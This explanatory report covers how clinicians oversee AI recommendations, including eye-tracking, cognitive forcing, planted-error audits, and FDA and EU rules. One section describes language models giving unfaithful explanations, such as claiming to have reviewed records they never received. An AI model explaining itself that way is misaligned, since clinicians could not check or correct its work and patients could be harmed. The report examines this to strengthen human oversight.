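*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors look at an AI's explanations more when its advice is dangerous, as they might if explanations help them reject bad advice. In a simulated hospital room, 19 intensive-care doctors each examined a mannequin, read its chart and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctor looked.

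The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The doctors looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

This doesn't prove that the doctors ignored the explanations. The study was too small to detect a moderate difference, and the doctors saw all four explanations at once, so it can't show how any one explanation would work alone. Looking more often also doesn't necessarily mean checking more carefully, since the pharmacists looked longer at the pills but decided sooner.

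The doctors had also chosen their own doses before they saw the AI's, just as the German dermatologists had rated each lesion first, so they could reject a dangerous dose without reading the reasons for it. Explanations might matter more in a refill queue, where the doctor hasn't formed an opinion before seeing the recommendation.

The doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it. On average, they rated the explanations in general 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. A hospital that surveys its clinicians could therefore find that they value explanations they rarely read.

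### Why written reasons may not be the real ones

A doctor who reads an AI's explanation may assume it describes how the AI made its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models (2025)* treats faithfulness as essential in fields such as medicine, where lives depend on the result. A language model's written reasons can be unfaithful even when they are sensible.

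The model produces its answer through a very large number of internal calculations. Its explanation is more text generated by the same process, not a record of those calculations. If the model writes "renew" before its reasons, that word is part of the text it continues when it writes them. The most likely continuation is a case for renewing, whatever led the model to write "renew".

Asking the model for its reasons before its answer helps somewhat, because the answer then depends partly on what the model wrote. But the answer can still depend on things the text leaves out. A model might recommend renewing a prescription mainly because most similar requests in its training data ended in renewal, while its explanation mentions only the patient's three years of regular fills.

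In an extreme example, the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues used one AI model to diagnose the image and a separate language model, GPT-4V, to write the reasons. GPT-4V had no part in the diagnosis, so it could only offer plausible reasons for another system's answer. A company could build a refill queue the same way, and the doctor could not tell from the screen.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People, too, often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be worth checking. A correct, recent potassium result helps a doctor decide on a refill even if the AI's recommendation didn't depend on it.

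The argument works for claims that the doctor can check, but not for claims about what the AI did. A sentence such as "I reviewed the record and found no recent hospital admissions" could appear in an explanation even if the system never received any hospital records. A doctor who believes that sentence might skip the search that would find the discharge note. The doctor also can't assume that the AI considered a risk that its explanation doesn't mention. It is safer to treat the explanation as a list of claims to verify, and to use the software's log to see which records it searched.

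Unfaithful explanations also make a model's errors harder to predict. If the explanations cite blood results but the recommendations depend mostly on the fill history, a doctor who has read a hundred explanations will have the wrong idea of when to distrust the model.

### Sources that are quick to check

Citations could solve part of this problem by pointing the doctor to a source outside the model. How much they help depends on how precisely they identify that source.

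A vague citation can make checking too slow to be worthwhile. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI (2026)* tested language models on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited sources by author and year, such as "Wolfe et al., 2016". A search for that citation in a medical research database returned over 600 results. The paper estimates that tracing such a reference takes two to five minutes per claim. Tracing one for each of 200 refills would take about seven to 17 hours.

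Even a precise citation may not support the claim beside it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine (2025)* tested two older models that answered medical questions with passages from a search system. Experts judged that 41% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o were relevant, and 43% of those cited by Llama 3.1 8B. The models also cited some references the search had not found, and the researchers could not confirm that all of these existed.

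Exact quotations are easier to check, because software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction (2026)*, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed this check, compared with 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Three small models, including Haiku, failed to attach an exact quotation to over 40% of their claims. As with confidence markers, switching to a cheaper model could make the display much less useful. Even when a quotation passes the check, a doctor still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

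Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman built a display that comes close to putting the evidence beside each claim. It summarises a patient's records, and clicking any sentence in the summary takes the clinician to a sentence with a similar meaning in the original notes. The clinician does not have to search a long note, as they would if the summary cited only the whole note.

Matching by meaning could still miss the error in the chlorthalidone case, however. If the summary listed chlorthalidone as a current medication, the closest match might be an old clinic note that also lists it. The doctor would click, see that the two agree, and have no reason to look for the later note recording that the drug was stopped. A display that also showed the most recent mention of the drug would be more likely to expose the error.

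Physicians may not check an AI's sources at all. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance (2026)* reports an experiment in which physicians judged written dermatology cases with an AI that cited its sources. The paper concludes that a displayed citation can replace checking when it should prompt physicians to check. This happened even when the AI was wrong, so no source could truly have supported its answer. Physicians might be more careful with live patients than with written cases, though they would also have less time.

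### What the FDA requires

In the United States, whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning also affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that the software lets a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

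The FDA explains how it applies this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. It also recommends telling the clinician about relevant gaps in a patient's data, such as missing or unexpected values. This recommendation would cover the missing laboratory results in the chlorthalidone case.

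The exemption doesn't cover every queue. Software that analyses medical scans remains a regulated device, however well its recommendations are explained, and so does software that gives this kind of advice directly to patients.

The condition concerns what a clinician is able to review, so a queue that puts its reasoning behind a click might satisfy it even if nobody ever clicks. The reasons a language model writes may also not be the basis of its recommendation, so a doctor who reads them carefully may have reviewed only an argument for the recommendation. Showing the patient data that the system used would come closer to what the law describes.

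The FDA does not consider software for time-critical decisions eligible for the exemption, partly because a hurried clinician can't properly weigh other information. Refills are rarely that urgent, but a long queue can hurry a doctor just as much.

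## Design changes meant to make clinicians check, and how to test them

Doctors may not read the evidence they are shown, so some designers add a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. For example, a refill queue might hide the AI's recommendation until the doctor has entered a decision.

### Where cognitive forcing comes from

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing functions to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop before they act on a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in an often-cited 2021 experiment.

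People recruited online looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

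| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. On the questions the AI got wrong, it restored a little under half of the accuracy people had lost because of the AI's mistakes, but they still did better without AI.

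Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that on those questions people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing protected people from some bad advice, but it probably also led them to ignore some good advice.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's mistakes best with the systems they liked and trusted least. If a hospital let its staff vote on a queue's layout, they might therefore choose one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

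The three forcing designs didn't clearly differ from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether a delay works better than judging first. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most from the forcing designs but liked them less than other participants did.

### An AI that slowly fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having participants judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, using an AI that got steadily worse. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors.

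Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The screen also showed two pictures of each sound. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

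Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the wrong recommendations there. Those who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%.

When the researchers asked open questions afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. A hospital that relies on its clinicians to report a failing AI could therefore go a long time without learning of even a severe failure.

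### Why judging first may have failed

In the judge-first group, final answers got clearly worse over the session, but first answers did not, even in the last block. People in this group were often forming a correct opinion and then giving it up for a wrong one, which the extra step was supposed to prevent.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively explain this by the order in which confidence and trust fell. Participants became less sure of their first answers by the third block, while their trust in the AI fell clearly only in the fourth. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were bad at listening to hearts. A doctor who records a first answer can compare it with the AI's, but the comparison doesn't show which is right.

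The participants' inexperience could have made this worse. Nearly half had no professional experience, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5. The German dermatologists described earlier, who also judged first, gave up only 14% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But they had heard that their AI was about 80% accurate, so the difference may not be due to expertise.

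I would not conclude that judging first makes errors more likely. The gap in the last block was only 12.5 percentage points, and scores varied widely. A simple comparison of the two groups in that block, using the averages and spreads that Schlicker and colleagues report, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence is stronger that the difference between the groups changed over the four blocks. Averaged over the whole session, the groups did about equally well.

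The last block also combined AI errors with mismatched pictures, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the result. The mismatch can't fully explain the wrong final answers, because the judge-first group's initial answers to the same recordings stayed accurate. But the mismatch could still have made people less sure of those answers and more willing to change them.

All participants went through the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. A system that is wrong ten times in a row is also very different from a refill AI that is wrong on four items in 200. The experiment is good evidence that judging first can fail, but it doesn't show how often it would fail in an ordinary queue.

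### Radiologists who kept their first answer

Experienced readers can have the opposite problem. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and the other eight saw them after giving their own answers.

The eight radiologists who judged first made 10,560 decisions and changed only 70 of them after seeing the AI's results. They changed about 5% of the answers that the AI disagreed with, although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall.

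| Accuracy on the findings with the clearest right answers | AI shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have weakened the AI's influence both when it was right and when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed (91% with the AI shown first, 90% with judging first). These totals are not very informative, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" would have scored 93%.

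The order mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one, radiologists agreed with it 67% of the time if they saw the flag first and 65% if they made their own judgment first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists checked more carefully when a mistake could kill the animal, though Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results.

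Other experiments support having clinicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Yin and colleagues, in which physicians engaged more deeply with AI advice and diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own diagnosis.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a clear benefit from judging first among trainee teachers, who read descriptions of classroom problems and chose a plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who had made their own judgment before seeing it. When the advice was sound, their odds were about 18%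 lower, a difference that could be chance or a real loss.

The teachers had the relevant facts in front of them, so they could base their first answer on the same evidence that exposed the AI's mistake. A doctor with a refill request would have to open the chart to form a useful opinion. If the doctor entered "renew" for the chlorthalidone request just because the drug is common and the patient has taken it for years, the AI's recommendation would then match. The record would show agreement, although neither judgement took the hospital stay into account.

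### Advice that appears only on disagreement

A queue could hide the AI's recommendation unless it conflicts with the clinician's decision. Kim and colleagues tried this with 50 pharmacists checking pills. In one set of 100 bottles, the AI's tick boxes were visible from the start. In another, the AI stayed hidden until a pharmacist's answer contradicted it, and a message then prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the answer. The pharmacists rated their trust in the AI after each bottle.

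Pharmacists' trust in the AI changed by an average of 15 points out of 100 after an interruption, compared with 6 points when the advice was always visible and 3 when the hidden AI agreed. The researchers report that trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right drug. However, their table lists fewer than 100 bottles of that kind for each type of advice, while the mix of bottles they describe should have produced about 800. The rows may be mislabeled, so it is unclear which kind of AI error reduced trust the most.

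The analysis also doesn't cover whether pharmacists stopped more wrong drugs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, so a change in trust can't show which timing is safer.

By the paper's counts, the AI interrupted pharmacists to challenge 1,031 of 4,774 decisions and was right in only 194 of those cases (19%), largely because the researchers chose bottles that lowered its accuracy to 79%. At the model's normal accuracy of 98.5%, and with pharmacists erring as often as they did in the experiment, it would challenge about 63 bottles in 1,000 and be right about 49 times, which would give pharmacists much better reason to take the message seriously.

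This design suits pill checks because pharmacists can judge a bottle in a few seconds and the AI adds no work when it agrees with them. It suits refills less well because the doctor would have to decide every request without help. It also doesn't catch mistakes that the clinician and the AI both make.

### What other remedies would cost

Clinicians have limited time for a queue, so the benefit of each proposed remedy has to justify the time it takes. The table applies several remedies to the queue of 200 refills, which the doctor has 50 minutes to finish. The 30-second delay is the one Buçinca and colleagues used, and the other times are assumptions.

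| Change | Time for 200 refills | What a hurried doctor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Check the chart and record a decision before seeing the advice | 150 minutes | Enter "renew" without opening the chart |
| Type a reason for each acceptance (15 seconds) | 50 minutes | Paste the same phrase every time |
| Wait 30 seconds for each recommendation | 100 minutes | Answer messages while waiting |
| Sign in batches of no more than ten (3 seconds a batch) | 1 minute | Sign 20 times without reading |
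| Withhold advice on the 20 least certain items | 15 minutes | Assume the other 180 are safe |
| Show the deciding evidence beside each item | No added step | Ignore it |

**Required reasons** could work because a doctor who has to explain an approval may notice that they have no basis for it. They would also make approving less easy relative to rejecting. But a doctor can write "stable on current dose" for almost any refill, and picking the first option from a drop-down menu is even easier. It would be more useful to ask for something the doctor can find only in the chart, such as the date and value of the last sodium result. Software could check the answer against the laboratory record, but if it can already find the result, it could show it to the doctor instead of asking for it.

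Few studies have directly tested requiring people to give a reason for accepting AI advice. In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers in both groups had to choose a reason as well as a plan, so the results can't show whether choosing a reason helped.

A delay gives people time to form their own view if they can look at relevant information while they wait. Buçinca's participants could study the photograph of the meal. A doctor waiting for a refill recommendation would see only the patient's name and the drug, unless the screen also showed recent results and hospital stays. Even a five-second delay for each recommendation would take up 17 of the doctor's 50 minutes.

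Limiting batch size adds very little time to reviews and probably achieves little. Cigna says its doctors received no more than 50 claims at once, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. A limit of ten might help a doctor notice a dose ten times too high in one of the rows, but it wouldn't make the patient's chart any easier to open.

Hospitals could instead allow bulk approval only for drugs that do little harm if the AI is wrong. Suppose that 80 of the 200 requests are for such drugs, and that errors are spread evenly across requests. The doctor approves those 80 together and spends the 50 minutes on full checks of 66 of the other 120. The doctor can still expect to catch about one in four of all errors. But every error caught now involves a drug that could do serious harm, so the catch rate for those drugs rises from 26% to 44%.

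This seems the best of the cheap options, but it depends on the list of low-harm drugs. Chlorthalidone could easily end up on the list because it is old, familiar and taken safely by millions of people. A list based only on the drug also can't identify patients for whom a usually harmless medicine is dangerous.

Withholding the AI's least certain recommendations removes answers that the doctor might accept too easily. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for pharmacies, where the AI would interrupt only when its confidence was high. But the doctor has to decide the withheld cases without help, and high-confidence errors still get through, as with any cut-off between confidence bands. The 180 recommendations still shown may also look safer than they are, because the doctor knows that the system has removed the doubtful ones.

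Showing the deciding evidence, or at least linking to it, is the only remedy in the table that could reduce the doctor's work, because it makes each check quicker. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues give some reason to expect that clinicians would use evidence they can take in at a glance. This remedy also depends more than the others on complete records. For the chlorthalidone patient, the most useful line to show might be "no hospital records received".

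### When an extra step becomes a habit

Doctors will probably come to do any step automatically if its answer is the same 98% of the time. They learn that the reason box accepts anything, or that they can close the warning without consequences, and the step then takes time without making them think.

The experiments on cognitive forcing were too short to show whether its effects last. Participants answered 13 questions with each design in Buçinca's study and 12 in Yan's, and classified 40 heart sounds in the study by Schlicker and colleagues. A doctor would review more items than that on the first morning. A design that works in such an experiment may no longer work after six months of use in a hospital.

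Using a step less often might preserve its effect. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most demanding designs for the few decisions where they are likely to make a difference. If the queue asked the doctor to judge first on a random 20 of the 200 refills, full chart checks on those 20 would take 15 minutes. The doctor couldn't predict which refills would require this, but could still approve the other 180 unread. The hospital would have to measure whether the habit of checking carried over to those 180.

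### Planting errors in a live queue

The most direct way to measure checking is to put known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar, called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to respond as if it were real. The screen then shows that the image was a test.

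No passenger is in danger if a screener misses the image, because the weapon doesn't exist. But a planted refill error could become a real prescription, so a hospital would need to stop it before it reached the pharmacy.

1. Pharmacists and doctors write realistic errors, such as a wrong dose or a drug that another doctor has stopped. They include some that are visible on the row and some that are visible only in the chart.
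2. The software attaches each error to an invented patient, or to a copy of a real request. A colleague handles the real request separately, so that the patient doesn't have to wait.
3. The system blocks every planted item from leaving the queue, whatever the reviewer decides. Staff test this block before they plant anything.
4. The reviewer makes a decision, and the software records it.
5. The screen then tells the reviewer that the item was a test and shows the error.

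Reviewers should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. It also makes sense to use the results to judge the screen and the workload before judging any individual, because reviewers who fear punishment might start rejecting everything doubtful or put their effort into recognising the tests.

Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms into a screening service, showing that researchers can plant cases in a working clinic. Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafted messages, but the physicians in their experiment were not working with real patients.

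### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors and the doctors catch 14. The catch rate is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. With so few errors, luck has a large effect, so the hospital should also calculate a range of plausible values. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 out of 20, it runs from about 48% to 85%.

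If 2% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a catch rate of 70% would let six errors through in every 1,000 items. At the ends of the interval, about three or ten would get through. The hospital has learned little more than that its doctors are neither approving everything unread nor catching nearly every error.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
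| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

Comparing two designs takes more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85% in the share of errors caught, a hospital would need about 120 planted errors with each design. At four per session of 200 items, that is 30 sessions per design, or three for each of ten doctors. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger than the formula gives, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

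The hospital should also include recommendations it knows to be right and count how often doctors reject them, because a doctor who rejects every item will catch all the planted errors. If doctors reject 3 of 60 right recommendations under the old design and 12 of 60 under the new one, the new design may be delaying treatment for many patients while helping doctors catch only a few more errors.

Adding four planted errors to a queue that already contains four errors doubles the error rate, and people tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate when no errors are planted. The higher rate could be a benefit if the tests keep doctors alert, but the hospital would have to continue the tests to keep it.

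The tests also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. If nobody thinks to include a case with a missing discharge note, the hospital won't learn from them how its doctors handle one. It would still need to audit a random sample of approved items against complete records. Schlicker and colleagues add that hospitals and developers are often better placed than a busy physician to detect a failing AI, because they can track its output over many patients.

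### Why approval rates and review times are weaker evidence

A hospital can get approval rates and review times from its software without planting wrong recommendations in the queue, but a new design can change both measures without changing how well doctors check. If doctors must wait 30 seconds before responding to each recommendation, the median review time will rise even if nobody reads more of the chart. If they must type a reason for approving but not for rejecting, the approval rate may fall because rejecting takes less work than approving.

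If the approval rate drops from 97% to 94%, the doctors may be stopping more errors, or they may be refusing medicine to more patients who should have had it. Researchers can tell which by measuring how often the doctors reject the planted errors and how often they reject the items known to be correct.

Median times also hide the few items that matter. A doctor who spends five seconds on each of 180 routine refills and 105 seconds on each of 20 doubtful ones has a median of five seconds. Another who leaves each of the same 200 items open for 15 seconds while talking to a colleague has a median of 15 seconds. Both doctors take 50 minutes, but the first is much more likely to have found a problem.

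In Fogliato's study, for example, radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's results and those who saw the results at once both averaged about 190 seconds an image, but the second group followed the AI's flags more often. Times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a moderate difference in average time, but a manager who looked only at the averages would not have seen that the two groups were using the AI differently.

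### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI according to risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must supply each system in a way that enables those people to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

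Awareness is a modest goal that a company might try to meet with a training slide or a warning on the login page, neither of which would make the discharge note easier to find. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention batch approval. It requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, but has no such rule for medical recommendations.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on the companies that provide AI and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. That criticism seems fair for review queues, because although the company may build the select-all button, the hospital decides that one doctor will review 200 refills in 50 minutes.

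Still, Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a company could use planted errors to show that its screen allows it. Such evidence would be useful because the option to override an AI may not be enough to make oversight effective. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could override the AI on every recording, but they still accepted 42% of its wrong answers in the last block.

These duties don't yet apply to medical systems. According to National Law Review, an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms that the later date applies to AI covered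 by the EU's rules on medical devices and diagnostic tests. A tool that only drafts messages might not count as a medical device, in which case it wouldn't come under the high-risk rules by this route.

The amendment lets machinery makers follow their own sector's safety rules instead of overlapping AI requirements, but it doesn't do the same for makers of medical devices. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, says the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices.

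That could change before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on revising those rules.
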